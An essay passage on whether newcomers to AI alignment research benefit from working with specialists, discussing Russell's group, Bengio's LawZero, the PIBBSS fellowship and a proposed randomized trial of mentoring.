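Marklund and colleagues drew on research by Rohin Shah and others at Berkeley when they defined the value of a world unrelated to human wishes. Shah had pointed out that the present state of the world contains clues to what people want, because people have arranged much of it. He was a doctoral student in Russell's group and later became one of the insiders who debated Yudkowsky. Russell, the senior scientist in this case, helped to train the specialists whom a newcomer would now want as partners.

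Russell's success is only weak evidence that the chemist could do without a partner, because Russell had barely changed field. In the late 1990s he was already working on how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which became the basis of much of the group's research. He also had a grant of about $5.5 million and the standing to attract excellent students. The centre started without insiders but soon employed Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI.

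Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, took a similar route when he founded LawZero, a non-profit that the Alignment Project funds to develop what he calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also wants the system to track where its information came from and how far to trust it. Like Russell, Bengio knew the technology thoroughly before he turned to its dangers. Founding a group seems a much better plan for someone with that background than for someone who still has to learn how a neural network works.

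### The PIBBSS fellowship

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship comes closer to deliberate pairing than the Alignment Project does. Since 2022 it has brought researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy into alignment for about three months in the summer and matched them with mentors in the field. Most fellows are doctoral students or recent graduates, who have less to unlearn than senior scientists and probably find it easier to take instruction.

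The best-known research connected with the organisation came from a longer affiliate position. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, worked with three others on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small neural network to predict symbols from a process with hidden states, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each symbol. These beliefs formed a fractal when plotted, and the researchers found the same shape in the network's internal activity. The network had learned a good deal about the process, although its only task was to predict the next symbol.

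The theory came from Riechers's earlier field. One of his co-authors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had helped to found Timaeus, so the paper is an example of newcomers to the field working with an insider. Shai and Riechers later started Simplex, which Resolution names as one of the excellent organisations working on alignment theory.

That is a good result for a small programme, but the organisation can't claim all the credit, because Shai began the work on a different grant before he became an affiliate. It also picks promising applicants, some of whom would have entered the field anyway, so a list of its successful alumni would not show how much its mentors contributed.

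### No comparison so far

None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison of recruits who worked with an alignment specialist and recruits who did not. The Alignment Project could not easily make one from its first round, because all 101 shortlisted applicants were due to have a sponsor. The 41 who were then rejected got neither the money nor any further advice, so comparing them with the 60 winners would at best measure the combined effect of both. The panel also presumably chose the better proposals. PIBBSS could follow applicants it narrowly rejected, but it would struggle to isolate the effect of a mentor, because fellows also get a stipend and one another's company.

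A lottery would be better. The institute could offer half its recipients a specialist who works on the project one day a week, and the rest the usual conversations. Judges who did not know which projects had a specialist could assess the results after a few years.

Even then, 60 projects would be too few to give a confident answer. Suppose a quarter of the projects without a specialist produced something useful, and half of those with one did. With 30 projects in each group, the usual statistical test would detect this doubling only about half the time. Several funders would have to run the same lottery. The judges would also need to come from different schools of alignment research, because otherwise the result might show only which specialists had taught newcomers to please the judges.
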